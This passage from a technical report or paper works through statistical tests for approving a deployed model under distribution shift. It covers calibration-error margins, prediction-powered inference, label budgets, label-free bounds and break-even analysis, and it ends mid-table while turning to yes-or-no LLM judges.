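The table compares the rules for 200 labels. Its last two columns give the chance of approving a model that has lost exactly four points and one that has lost nothing. The second model has a residual standard deviation of 0.27 instead of 0.35 because it is more accurate and so makes fewer of the errors that cause large residuals.

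| Rule | Required lead over the limit (spread 0.35) | Approval at the limit | Approval of an undegraded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in margin | 0.005 | 42% | 97% |
| Normal upper bound, γ = α = 0.05 | 0.046 | 3% | 58% |
| Hoeffding upper bound, γ = α = 0.05 | 0.178 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| One standard error, α = 0.05 | 0.041 | 5% | 66% |

The normal upper bound guarantees only that a model at the limit is approved at most 10% of the time. The actual rate is 3%, because the method adds separate allowances for two sources of noise, as if both errors were always at their worst together. Using a single standard error approves models at the limit the full 5% of the time, and it also approves more sound models. It is the better choice when the normal approximation is trustworthy and the labelled sample is used for only one decision. An upper bound is more convenient when the provider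 wants to publish one fixed margin or needs an exact bound for the labels.

### The connection to prediction-powered inference

The first two terms in the numerator, the estimated accuracy minus the measured error, are an estimate of the model's true accuracy on the target:

(1/N) · Σ p(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) · Σ (p(xᵢ) − cᵢ)

where x̃ⱼ are the unlabelled cases. This is the estimator that Angelopoulos and colleagues use for an average, with the score as the prediction and correctness as the outcome. They call the second term the rectifier, and their confidence interval contains the same two variances for the target as the test above. They also point out that it is an old idea: in survey sampling it is the difference estimator. What Pouget and colleagues propose is therefore prediction-powered inference without its standard error.

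The estimator is unbiased however bad the scores are, because any constant overestimate appears in both terms and cancels. Better scores only make it more precise. In the running example, the labels alone would give an accuracy estimate with a variance of 0.141 / 200. Using the scores replaces 0.141 with 0.35² = 0.1225, which is about 13% lower, and the noise from the 5,000 unlabelled scores adds little to the variance. The 200 labels combined with the scores therefore give about the same precision as 230 labels alone.

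That is a modest gain from a correctness estimator. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a rule of thumb for its size. When unlabelled data are plentiful, the predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a share equal to R², the squared correlation between prediction and outcome. In the example, the correlation between score and correctness is about 0.36, so R² is about 0.13. For a single average, they show that any method that uses the predictions linearly, as this one does, still needs at least a share 1 − R² of the original labels. When prediction and outcome are both yes-or-no values, this limit applies to any method.

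At an accuracy of 0.83, a calibrated estimator would need scores with a standard deviation of about 0.27 to halve the number of labels needed, so it would have to separate right answers from wrong ones fairly sharply. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the number of labels needed falls by about 2%.

Using an estimator can also make the measurement less precise. If its scores were unrelated to correctness but varied as much as in the example, the residual variance would be 0.141 + 0.0225, which is 16% more than for the labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with far more unlabelled than labelled cases, the estimator helps only if its covariance with the outcome is more than half the variance of its predictions. In the example, that means a correlation of at least 0.20.

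The standard remedy, from *PPI++* (2023), is to multiply the scores by a weight λ in both terms. Setting λ = 1 gives the estimator above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the labels. The best λ depends on the covariance between score and correctness, which the analyst normally estimates from the same labels. *PPI++* claims that the resulting estimator is never worse than classical inference.

That holds for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact variance for small ones and shows that estimating λ increases it. For normally distributed data, the tuned estimator beats the labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With cross-fitting, which splits the labels into halves, estimates λ on each half and applies it to the other, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2).

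Correctness is not normally distributed, but as a rough guide an estimator with a correlation of 0.36 needs about 20 labels to break even under cross-fitting. With a correlation of 0.1, it needs just over 200, and even a perfectly chosen λ would save only 1% of the labels. Eyre and Madras (2024) had also found, in *Regression for the Mean*, that the tuned method can do worse than labels alone when labels are scarce. They traced this to the instability of least-squares regression in small samples and proposed two variants that use more robust regression.

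An interval that is too narrow is a greater danger for approval decisions than a bad λ, because it leads to extra false approvals. When the analyst uses the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the standard error, the calculated variance is always lower than that of the labels alone, even when the true variance is higher. Mani and colleagues showed this effect on data from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting gave wider intervals with better coverage.

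A provider can avoid this by choosing λ before seeing any target labels, for instance from the source data, where labels are plentiful. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimator stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased. For a calibrated estimator, the best λ on the source data is close to 1, so the simple version above is a reasonable choice.

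Refitting the estimator on the target labels causes a similar problem. The measured error would be zero by construction, like δ_source on the provider's own fitting data, and its spread would look too small. In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), fitting a predictor to the same 200 labels used for the correction gave intervals with 87.1% coverage, compared with 94.9% for the labels alone. Fitting on one part of the labels and correcting on another restored coverage to 94.0%. With 400 labels, the shortfall from reusing them was much smaller (93.6% coverage). Song and colleagues found the same problem with satellite-based predictions of house prices and call it double-dipping.

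### How many labels to collect

A provider planning a labelled sample wants a good chance of approving a model that has not deteriorated. For such a model, the numerator of t is m on average. The test approves when the numerator exceeds 1.645 standard errors, and for this to happen 90% of the time, m has to be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors. Almost all the noise comes from the labels, so the standard error is about s_r / √n, and

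n = (2.927 × s_r / m)²

With s_r = 0.27 and m = 0.04, this gives about 390 labels. Including the noise from the unlabelled scores raises it to about 410. With labels alone, s_r becomes the standard deviation of correctness, which is 0.30 at an accuracy of 0.90:

| Tolerance m | Labels needed with the estimator | Labels needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,560 | 1,930 |
| 0.03 | 690 | 860 |
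| 0.04 | 390 | 480 |
| 0.05 | 250 | 310 |
| 0.10 | 60 | 80 |

These figures leave out the noise from the unlabelled scores and the source. This noise matters more for small tolerances, and at m = 0.02 it adds about a quarter to the number with the estimator.

The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the model's true loss and the tolerance. A model that has lost two of the four permitted points is only two points from the limit, so it needs more than 1,560 labels for the same 90% chance. A provider who expects some loss should plan for the number of labels that loss would require.

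Chen and colleagues offer an R package and an online calculator for such planning, with versions for comparing two groups. Their formulas are for two-sided tests, so entering a significance level of 0.10 gives the right number of labels for a one-sided approval test at the 0.05 level. Entering 0.05 would give about a quarter more labels than the test needs.

With a four-point tolerance, the estimator reduces the number of labels needed from 480 to about 390. A provider who can obtain 390 labels for every decision could probably obtain 480, and would then need neither the estimator nor the margin. Measuring the calibration error is useful mainly when one labelled sample can support several decisions about the same population, which requires the error to stay the same from one decision to the next.

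### Choosing which cases to label

Random selection is the simplest design, but it wastes labels on outputs that are almost certainly right. Suppose that 80% of a target's outputs score 0.95 and 20% score 0.60, and that both scores are accurate. The residual has a standard deviation of 0.22 in the high group and 0.49 in the low group. The most efficient design allocates labels in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation, so the low group gets 36% of the labels instead of 20%. For the same precision, this design needs about 14% fewer labels than the same design with proportional shares, and about 30% fewer than a random sample without the estimator.

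The analyst then has to average the residuals within each group and weight the groups by their true shares, 80% and 20%. The result stays unbiased even if the scores are wrong, because the design fixes every case's chance of selection. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) applies the same principle to individual cases. The analyst has a fixed labelling budget for a deployed classifier, selects each case with a known, non-zero probability, and uses that probability to estimate the error rate.

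Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, choose the cases to label one at a time and combine this with a correction from model predictions. On tabular and image data, their intervals reached the intended coverage with substantially fewer labels than existing methods needed. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the approach to monitoring medical AI after deployment, with several predictors to choose from for each case. It cites Dolin and colleagues (2025) for the view that scarce labels are the central open problem in that field.

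Without the weights, selecting uncertain cases can reverse the correction. The estimator discussed earlier had an overall error of +0.04, but its scores of 0.60 and 0.30 were 5 and 20 points too low, respectively. If an analyst labels only the outputs scoring 0.60 or less, because those seem most in need of checking, and takes a plain average, the measured error will be about −0.10. With m = 0.04, the adjusted tolerance becomes 0.14 when it should be zero.

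### Unrepresentative samples

All the calculations so far assume that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. If they do not, the standard error does not account for any resulting bias, and a larger sample does not reduce it. If the sampling makes δ̂ three points too low on average, the real tolerance is three points too high, whether there are 200 labels or 20,000.

The labels that are easiest to get are often unrepresentative. A lender, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it granted the loan. In the earlier example of day and night photographs that all score 0.90, the true error on the target is +0.075. If the labellers receive only daytime pictures, on which the model is right 95% of the time, the measured error is −0.05, and a tolerance of 0.04 becomes 0.09 instead of −0.035. The estimated accuracy is 0.90 on both populations, so the test approves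 a model whose accuracy has fallen by 7.5 points.

Comparing the scores of the labelled and unlabelled cases is an easy check. With 200 random cases and a standard deviation of 0.15, the two averages should rarely differ by more than about 0.02. Passing the check proves little, though. In the photograph example, every score is 0.90, so the two averages are equal and the check can't reveal a problem.

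The analyst can correct for missing labels by weighting each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of being labelled, provided that chance depends only on things recorded for every case, such as the region. Song and colleagues show that every method they examined, including using the labels alone, is biased if the chance still depends on the outcome after accounting for everything on record.

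The crudest safeguard is to count every selected case without a label as a wrong output. This is always safe, but if 20 of 200 labels are missing, it lowers an observed accuracy of 0.83 to about 0.75, a drop of twice the tolerance. Discarding cases on which two labellers disagree also introduces bias, since those are probably the harder cases.

A margin is also specific to the population on which the provider measured it. Pouget and colleagues describe collecting the sample from "a potential user", but another user's data may differ greatly. On their satellite images, the model's accuracy ranged from 33.5% for pictures taken in Africa in 2016 and 2017 to 68% for pictures taken in Europe in 2014. Since the estimator's error tended to grow as accuracy fell, a margin measured on European pictures would probably be too small for African ones.

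### Wrong labels

Labellers also make mistakes, and the direction of the mistakes matters. Suppose they accept a fifth of the wrong outputs as correct, which can easily happen if they see the model's answer before forming their own opinion. In the running example, the observed accuracy on the target rises from 0.83 to 0.864, and the measured error falls from 0.05 to 0.016. The adjusted tolerance is now 0.024 instead of −0.01, so the test allows a true loss of 7.4 points. The degraded model has lost seven points, so it counts as acceptable, and the test will approve it almost every time if the labelled, unlabelled and source samples are all large enough.

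Labellers can also make the rule stricter by rejecting correct outputs. If they reject 5% of them, the observed accuracy is about 0.79 and the measured error is about 0.09, so the provider will turn down sound models.

Using the same labelling procedure on the source and the target removes much of the problem. If labellers accept a share e of the wrong outputs in both places, an accuracy of A is measured as e + (1 − e) × A. The constant e cancels when the two accuracies are compared, so the measured drop is 1 − e times the true one. With e = 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.04, the test allows a true loss of five points, which is much closer to the intended four than 7.4 is. The provider can do this by giving the labellers a mixture of source and target cases without showing which is which. Source labels that came with the original dataset were made by other people under other instructions, so the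 errors may not cancel.

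## Setting a safety margin without deployment labels

Some providers cannot obtain target labels before they have to decide. They still have the labelled source data and the scores on the target, but they cannot set a margin that limits false approvals from these alone. They must also assume something about how the target differs from the source, and the size of the margin depends on that assumption.

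### Why unlabelled data are not enough

In the running example, the source estimate is 0.90, the target estimate is 0.88 and the tolerance is four points. Two target populations, A and B, could contain exactly the same inputs but have different correct answers. The deployed model would give the same outputs on both, and the estimator would give those outputs the same scores. If the model is right 88% of the time on A and 83% of the time on B, it has lost two points on A and seven on B, so only the drop on A is within the tolerance.

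A label-free rule uses only the source data, the unlabelled target data and perhaps a random number. These inputs have the same distribution for A and B, so the rule is equally likely to approve the model on each. If the rule limits false approvals to 5%, it approves the model on B, and therefore also on A, at most 5% of the time. More unlabelled data does not help, because larger samples from A and B also have the same distribution.

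Every target population has a counterpart like B, with the same inputs but with correct answers that make the model wrong on all of them. So a label-free rule that limits false approvals to 5%, whatever the labels are, can approve the model at most 5% of the time on any population, even one where its accuracy has not fallen. Approving 5% of requests at random, without using the data, meets the same limit and approves sound models at least as often.

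Pouget and colleagues come close to this in their Remark 4.5. Unless the calibration errors are known and small, they note, nobody can choose m' by their formula, so the filter has no guarantee on false approvals. The remark concerns their own test, whereas the argument above covers every label-free rule. They support the claim that calibrating on an unknown target is impossible by citing Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010). That paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studies how to learn a classifier for a target without labels. Its proofs use two labellings of the same target inputs, one with every label 1 and the other with every label 0. Any classifier's error rates on the two add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them.

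Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) move from learning to estimating accuracy in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, the source data and target inputs determine the target accuracy only if assumptions about the shift leave one possible relation between the target inputs and their labels, so no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

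They give an example in which the same data imply different error rates under two kinds of shift. A simplified version shows how large the difference can be. A screening model looks at one yes-or-no feature of a scan and outputs "healthy" or "ill". Half the people in the source are healthy. The model is right about 90% of the healthy people and 70% of the ill ones, so its accuracy is 80%, and it outputs "healthy" for 60% of people in the source. On the target, it outputs "healthy" for 84%.

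- Under label shift, the share of healthy people has risen to 90% and the model recognises each group as well as before. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.
- Under covariate shift, the mix of scans has changed but each output is as reliable as before. On the source, "healthy" was right 75% of the time and "ill" 87.5%, so accuracy is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%.

With a tolerance of two points, the model should pass under label shift and fail under covariate shift, and the unlabelled data provide no evidence for one kind of shift over the other.

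*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) proves that an algorithm needs an assumption about the target labels even if it may reject a target instead of certifying a result on it. Without one, it has to accept a bad target that looks exactly like a good one. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for classifiers that return several plausible labels, and theirs covers randomised rules. They note that their result does not apply under assumptions that link the two populations, such as covariate shift, label shift, or a limit on how much more common any case can be in the target than in the source. Both results are about the worst case, so a label-free rule may still work well on the shifts that a provider meets.

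### If accuracy at each score stays the same

Suppose that outputs with a given score are correct equally often on the source and the target. The provider can measure the gap between score and accuracy at each score level on the source, and the same gaps apply to the target. The calibration error on the target is their average:

δ_target = Σ (share of target outputs with score q) × (gap at score q)

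An average cannot exceed its largest term, so δ_target is at most G, the largest gap. This gives m' = m + δ_source − G. The table shows source data that would fit the running example:

| Estimated probability | Share of source | Share of target | Observed source accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.90 | 30% | 20% | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| 0.70 | 20% | 30% | 0.66 | +0.04 |

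The gaps cancel on the source, so δ_source is zero. G is 0.04, which makes m' zero. The test therefore approves the model only if its estimated accuracy has not dropped. The estimate has dropped from 0.90 to 0.88, so the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE.

The provider also knows how common each score is on the target, so it can calculate the average gap instead of using the largest gap as its upper limit. That gives δ_target = 0.005 and m' = 0.035, and the model passes easily. If the assumption holds, both margins are valid, and the one based on the largest gap is stricter than necessary. But that stricter margin allows a smaller loss when the assumption fails. In the running example, where the true error on the target is 0.05, the rule with m' = 0 tolerates a loss of five points, while the rule with m' = 0.035 tolerates 8.5.

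The gaps are estimates. If the source test set has 5,000 cases, the lowest group contains 1,000 of them, and its gap has a standard error of 0.015. An upper confidence bound on that gap, adjusted for looking at three groups, is 0.072, so a margin that accounts for sampling error is about seven points.

Covariate shift does not guarantee the assumption. Under covariate shift, the chance that the model is right about a particular input stays the same, but accuracy at a given score is an average over many inputs and can change with their mix. In the earlier photograph example, a larger share of night pictures lowered the accuracy at a score of 0.90. The assumption follows from covariate shift only in special cases, such as when the mix of inputs at each score does not change or when all inputs with the same score are equally hard. *Expectation Consistency Loss* derives a necessary and sufficient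 condition for a calibrated model to stay calibrated under covariate shift.

One method that Garg and colleagues tested relies on essentially this assumption. It measures accuracy at each level of the model's confidence on the source data, then reweights by how common each level is in the target data. After temperature scaling, its estimates were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points for product reviews, 4.3 for satellite images and 31.5 for a set of photographs with unfamiliar kinds of object. Some of this error may come from how the confidence levels were grouped, because the method was very sensitive to that choice in a separate simulation.

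A small labelled sample at a single score can refute the assumption. For example, source accuracy might be 90% at a score of 0.90. If the provider labels 200 target photographs with that score and finds that the model was right on 165, the assumption is almost certainly false, because a result that low would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples if it were true.

### If only the inputs shift

A provider who accepts covariate shift can reweight individual source cases instead of score levels. The weight of an input is its frequency on the target divided by its frequency on the source:

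w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Importance weighting estimates δ_target as the weighted average of the residuals (score minus correctness) on the labelled source cases. The adjusted tolerance is m + δ_source minus this estimate, or minus an upper confidence bound for δ_target.

In the photograph example, daytime pictures make up 80% of the source and 50% of the target, so they get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Night pictures go from 20% to 50% and get a weight of 2.5. The average residual is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 for daytime pictures and 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20 for night pictures, so

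δ_target = 0.8 × 0.625 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.075

With a tolerance of 0.04, m' is −0.035, which is the right correction, and the provider has found it without any target labels. Calculating the weights required distinguishing day from night, although running the estimator did not.

The weights make the estimate noisier. With 5,000 source cases, the standard error is 0.008, nearly twice what it would be without weights. If only 2% of the source were night pictures and the target were still half night, each night picture would have a weight of 25. Half of the estimate would then come from 100 source pictures, and the standard error would be 0.023, about the same as with 200 labelled target cases.

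The populations also have to overlap, because source data contain no information about inputs that never occur there. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with points on a line, where the source consists of the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both populations, so none changes its label. The populations look alike because their points are closely interleaved, yet a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong almost everywhere on the target.

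A provider can bound the effect of unfamiliar inputs by assuming that all outputs on them are wrong. If a share u of the target lies outside the range of the source, those cases add at most u times their average score to δ_target. With u = 5% and an average score of 0.88, the bound is 4.4 points, which exceeds the whole tolerance in the running example.

In practice nobody knows the two frequencies for something as complex as a photograph. Ben-David and colleagues point out that in realistic cases the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, so any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under strong assumptions about how the two populations are related, the number of cases a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Providers therefore calculate weights from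 a few features, such as the region or the time of day. This replaces covariate shift with the stronger assumption that accuracy for each combination of those features stays the same in deployment.

The assumption is false if some target inputs have no counterpart in the source. Exact weights average 1 over the source when there are no such inputs, and an average of 0.9 means that a tenth of the target is outside the source's range. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 hides this. The assumption is also false if the correct answer for the same kind of input changes, for example when a bank tightens its definition of fraud. Unlabelled data cannot show such a change, and reweighting can then make the model worse. Ben-David and colleagues give two learning problems with the same labelled source data and the same target inputs. Training on reweighted data succeeds completely in one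 and fails completely in the other, where ordinary training would have worked.

Under label shift, the method weights source cases by how common their class is on the target relative to the source. In the screening example, the provider can work out from the 84% of "healthy" outputs that 90% of people on the target are healthy, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Healthy source cases then get a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and ill ones a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The provider has to decide which kind of shift applies before calculating anything.

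### If the target is a mixture of known subgroups

A provider may not know the proportions of the target but may be confident about what it consists of. Pouget and colleagues give the example of credit scoring, where a lender's new customers could include more people with short credit histories, a group that the source contains but underrepresents. If the target is a mixture of subgroups of the source, and the cases within each subgroup are like those in the source, then

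δ_target = Σ (share of subgroup g in the target) × δ_g

where δ_g is the calibration error in subgroup g. The largest δ_g limits δ_target for every possible mixture, so the provider does not need to know the proportions.

An ordinary estimator gives a limit too large to be useful. In the photograph example, the error is +0.20 for night pictures, so m' = 0.04 − 0.20 = −0.16, and no model with a source estimate of 0.90 can pass. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes the limit smaller by calibrating the estimator on many subgroups at once. A typical algorithm finds a subgroup and a score level where the average score differs from the observed accuracy by more than a chosen amount a. It shifts those scores to remove the difference and repeats this until no such case remains. Subgroups may overlap, so the provider can list "under 25" and "self-employed"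 without treating every combination as a separate group.

After this procedure, every δ_g is at most a, and m' = m + δ_source − a. If multicalibration reduced the error to at most 0.02 for both day and night pictures and δ_source were still zero, m' would be 0.02 for any mixture of the two.

The approval test only requires the average error in each subgroup to be small, which is easier to achieve with few labels than full multicalibration.

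The number of labeled source cases still limits the method. If a source test set of 5,000 cases contains 20 subgroups of 250 and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.27, the measured error in each subgroup has a standard error of 0.017. An upper bound that holds for all 20 subgroups at once with 95% confidence is then 4.8 points above each estimate. Even if every measured error were zero, the provider could not approve a model under a four-point tolerance unless its estimated accuracy had risen. With five subgroups of 1,000 cases, the bound would be about two points above each estimate.

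The assumption fails if the target contains a kind of case that the source does not, or if accuracy within a subgroup has changed. Garg and colleagues tested the first problem with four datasets built from ImageNet's class hierarchy, in which some targets keep the same broad classes but contain kinds of object that were not in the model's training data. On one of them, a set of living things, the model's average confidence after temperature scaling differed from its true accuracy by 10 points on average with familiar kinds and by 26 points with new ones. A provider can sometimes notice new kinds without labels, for example when a customer's region does not appear in the source data, but it needs labelled cases to detect a change in accuracy within a subgroup.

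### If the new user resembles past users

The remaining assumption concerns the model's past deployments instead of its inputs. Suppose that the provider has deployed the model to K users and measured the calibration error on labeled data from each. If the new user is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that the users' arrival order carries no information about their errors, then each of the K + 1 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the new user's error exceeds the largest past error with probability at most 1/(K + 1).

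The largest past error, δ_max, can therefore serve as an upper bound:

m' = m + δ_source − δ_max

The probability of a false approval is at most α + 1/(K + 1), by the same reasoning as for a confidence bound from labels. With K = 24 past users and α = 0.01, this bound is 5%. If the largest of the 24 errors was 0.03, then m' is 0.01 in the running example. The target estimate has dropped by 0.02, which is more than m', so the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE.

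The guarantee is weaker with fewer users. With nine, 1/(K + 1) alone is 10%. With many users, the provider can use a less extreme value, such as the second-largest past error, which the new error exceeds with probability at most 2/(K + 1). This argument is the basis of conformal prediction, a method for building sets of labels that contain the correct one with a chosen probability. Han and colleagues apply the argument to the scores of individual cases, but here each past user counts as one observation, so 10,000 labelled cases from a single user give K = 1.

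Noise in the past measurements tends to make δ_max larger. If 19 past users all had a true error of zero and the provider labelled 200 cases from each, the largest measured error would be about 0.035 on average. A margin of that size uses up most of a four-point tolerance, though the mistake is usually on the safe side. The probability also applies to only one new user. If the provider applies the same δ_max to 19 new users, the chance that at least one exceeds it can be as high as 50%.

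If errors grow over time, they are not exchangeable. If the three most recent of 19 users had the three largest errors, the odds against this happening by chance would be almost 1,000 to 1. The assumption also fails when a new user is of a different kind from the earlier ones. Garg and colleagues took an accuracy estimate based on changes in average confidence and fitted a correction to it on labelled, shifted datasets with familiar kinds of object. When they applied the correction to new kinds in the set of living things, it reduced the average error from 24 points to 13, which is still too large for approving a model within four points.

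### Label-free bounds from 2025 and 2026

Some proposed bounds do not fit any of these four assumptions. One group of methods starts from *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023). The analyst trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on the source and disagree with it as often as possible on the target. The disagreement discrepancy is the disagreement rate on the target minus the disagreement rate on the source. If this difference would be no larger with the true labels in place of the critic, the model's error on the target is at most its error on the source plus the discrepancy, apart from a correction for sample size.

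Suppose a model has an error of 10% on the source data, and a critic disagrees with it on 1% of source examples and 6% of target examples. The target error is then at most 15%. Accuracy could therefore fall by five points, so a tolerance of four points would not justify approval. If the two disagreement rates differed by only three points, the model could pass, provided the sample-size correction was below one point.

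The bound is reliable only if the critic is good enough. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that training can fail to find the largest disagreement because it optimises a stand-in for it. The bound then looks tighter, but the true error may be above it. A poorly trained critic can therefore cause false approvals, and the provider cannot tell from the discrepancy whether the critic is poor or the shift is harmless.

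*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) bounds how far conformal prediction can fall short of its intended coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label, without assuming any particular shift. The correct label's score on an unlabelled case is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all possible labels. Correia and Louizos say the resulting bounds may be relatively loose, and use them mainly to find better weights for the source data. They bound the shortfall averaged over all coverage levels, which is less useful to someone who needs one level. The same reasoning can only bound accuracy between 0 and 100%, because each output could be right or wrong. A tighter version replaces the extremes with the scores of random labels and of labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. It usually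 held in their experiments but has no guarantee.

The bound by Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, makes stronger assumptions and gives a number for accuracy as well. They assume that each class is as common on the target as on the source, and that inputs of each class have moved by no more than a known distance. A camera with known limits on noise and brightness might satisfy this. The model's margin, which is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival, must also change only gradually as the input changes. Their inequalities imply that

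accuracy on the target ≥ 1 − source loss − shift term

where the shift term is the distance moved times the fastest rate at which the margin can change. The source loss is 1 for a wrong output, and between 0 and 1 for a correct output whose margin is small. The bound is therefore below the source accuracy even when nothing has shifted. For a model with a source accuracy of 0.90, a loss of 0.13 and a shift term of 0.02, it guarantees an accuracy of 0.85. With a tolerance of four points, the provider could not approve the model.

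Siahkali and colleagues aimed for 80% coverage in their experiments on images with altered appearance and added noise. Their preferred method uses the model's outputs as labels where the model is confident and random labels elsewhere. On photographs from 100 classes with mild noise, it reached 93% coverage with an average of 15.2 labels per set, compared with 5.8 when they calibrated with real target labels. On handwritten digits with the strongest noise, coverage was only 53%. The method's label sets can therefore be larger than necessary under one shift and too small under another.

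Improving the estimator's calibration on the target does not avoid the problem, because the calibration itself depends on an estimate of target accuracy. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that existing calibration methods for unlabelled targets rely on an overly optimistic estimate, and overestimates cause false approvals. The chapter proposes a method based on a more realistic estimate, so its success depends on that estimate. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, finds the same dependence for models that classify the points of a network, such as papers linked by citations. In Bahi's analysis, target accuracy is the only unknown a provider needs to correct the scores. With standard label-free estimates of that accuracy, the correction halved the calibration error on artificial shifts but was unreliable on five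 real networks. A correction chosen with the true labels worked on all five. Needing the target accuracy makes the correction circular for approval, because a provider who knew that accuracy would not need corrected scores.

### Break-even analysis

If none of the assumptions is credible, the provider can still report how large the estimator's error would have to be to change the verdict. The test approves a model as long as

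μ_target − μ_source + m − (δ_target − δ_source) > 1.645 × standard error

so the break-even error, the largest value of δ_target − δ_source at which the model still passes, is

μ_target − μ_source + m − 1.645 × standard error

In the running example this is 0.88 − 0.90 + 0.04 − 0.005 = 0.015. The report to the decision-maker would then state that the model passes unless the estimator overestimates accuracy by at least 1.5 points more on the target than on the source. This statement describes the data in hand and needs no assumption about the shift. It does not give a false approval rate, so the decision-maker has to judge whether an error that large is likely.

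Measurements from other shifts help with that judgement. Garg and colleagues tested an estimate that adds the change in average confidence to the observed source accuracy. Its error is δ_target − δ_source, the safety margin itself, with the model's own confidence as the correctness estimator. They also proposed an alternative, average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold on the source so that the share of outputs above it equals the model's accuracy there, and takes the share above the same threshold on the target as the estimate. Its error on the source is zero by construction, so its error on the target is the margin that it needs. Both columns show the average absolute error in percentage points after temperature scaling:

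| Shift | Change in average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Satellite images | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet, newly collected or differently drawn pictures | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Microscope images of cells | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Four ImageNet-based sets, familiar kinds of object | 10.1 to 15.6 | 4.2 to 10.3 |
| The same four sets, new kinds of object | 21.2 to 29.3 | 6.6 to 18.3 |

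Every error in the first column is larger than the break-even error of 1.5 points. These are absolute errors, so some could be underestimates, which would lead to unnecessary rejections instead of false approvals. An estimator with more signals, such as the suitability filter's, may also do better. Still, the table gives a decision-maker little reason to trust the approval in the running example. Thresholded confidence would be a better starting point on all of these shifts, but Garg and colleagues show that it too can overestimate accuracy, for example when the target data lacks the clearest cases of each class.

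More unlabelled data barely changes the result. In the running example, unlimited samples would raise the break-even error only from 1.5 to 2 points, by removing the allowance for sampling noise. If the estimated accuracy had not dropped, the break-even error would be 3.5 points. The break-even error exceeds the tolerance only when the target estimate is higher than the source estimate, so a provider who sets a two-point tolerance is also relying on the estimator to be accurate to within about two points.

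The break-even error also determines how many labels the provider would need to check whether the estimate is accurate enough. If the error is really zero, the provider would need about 880 labelled target cases for an even chance of showing that it is below the break-even value of 1.5 points. If the estimated accuracy had not dropped, the break-even error would be 3.5 points, and about 160 cases would be enough.

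## Adjusting the threshold for a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts

The language-model judges discussed so far give a probability for each answer. Many organisations instead use a judge that only marks each answer as acceptable or not, so the estimated accuracy is the share of answers it accepts. Such a judge accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to allow for both kinds of error when setting the approval threshold.

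Their test compares the model's failure rate with a fixed limit, whereas the suitability filter compares two populations. A decision-maker with a source accuracy of 0.90 and a tolerance of four percentage points can still use their test by treating 0.90 as a fixed benchmark, which makes the limit on failures 14%.

### The judge's two error rates

Let R be the true failure rate, the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Two numbers describe the judge:

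- the true positive rate (TPR), the share of wrong answers that it flags;
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of correct answers that it flags.

"Positive" here means "flagged as wrong". Some other papers on judges count a correct answer as the positive, which swaps the roles of the two rates. The share of all answers that the judge flags is

F = TPR × R + FPR × (1 − R) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R

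Solving for R gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes as the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test:

R = (F − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that this estimate is unbiased if the two rates are known. In practice, an analyst has to plug in rates estimated from human labels.

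### Why an additive margin does not transfer

Take a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. The table shows what it reports for models of different quality:

| True failure rate | Share flagged | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Calibration error δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.08 |
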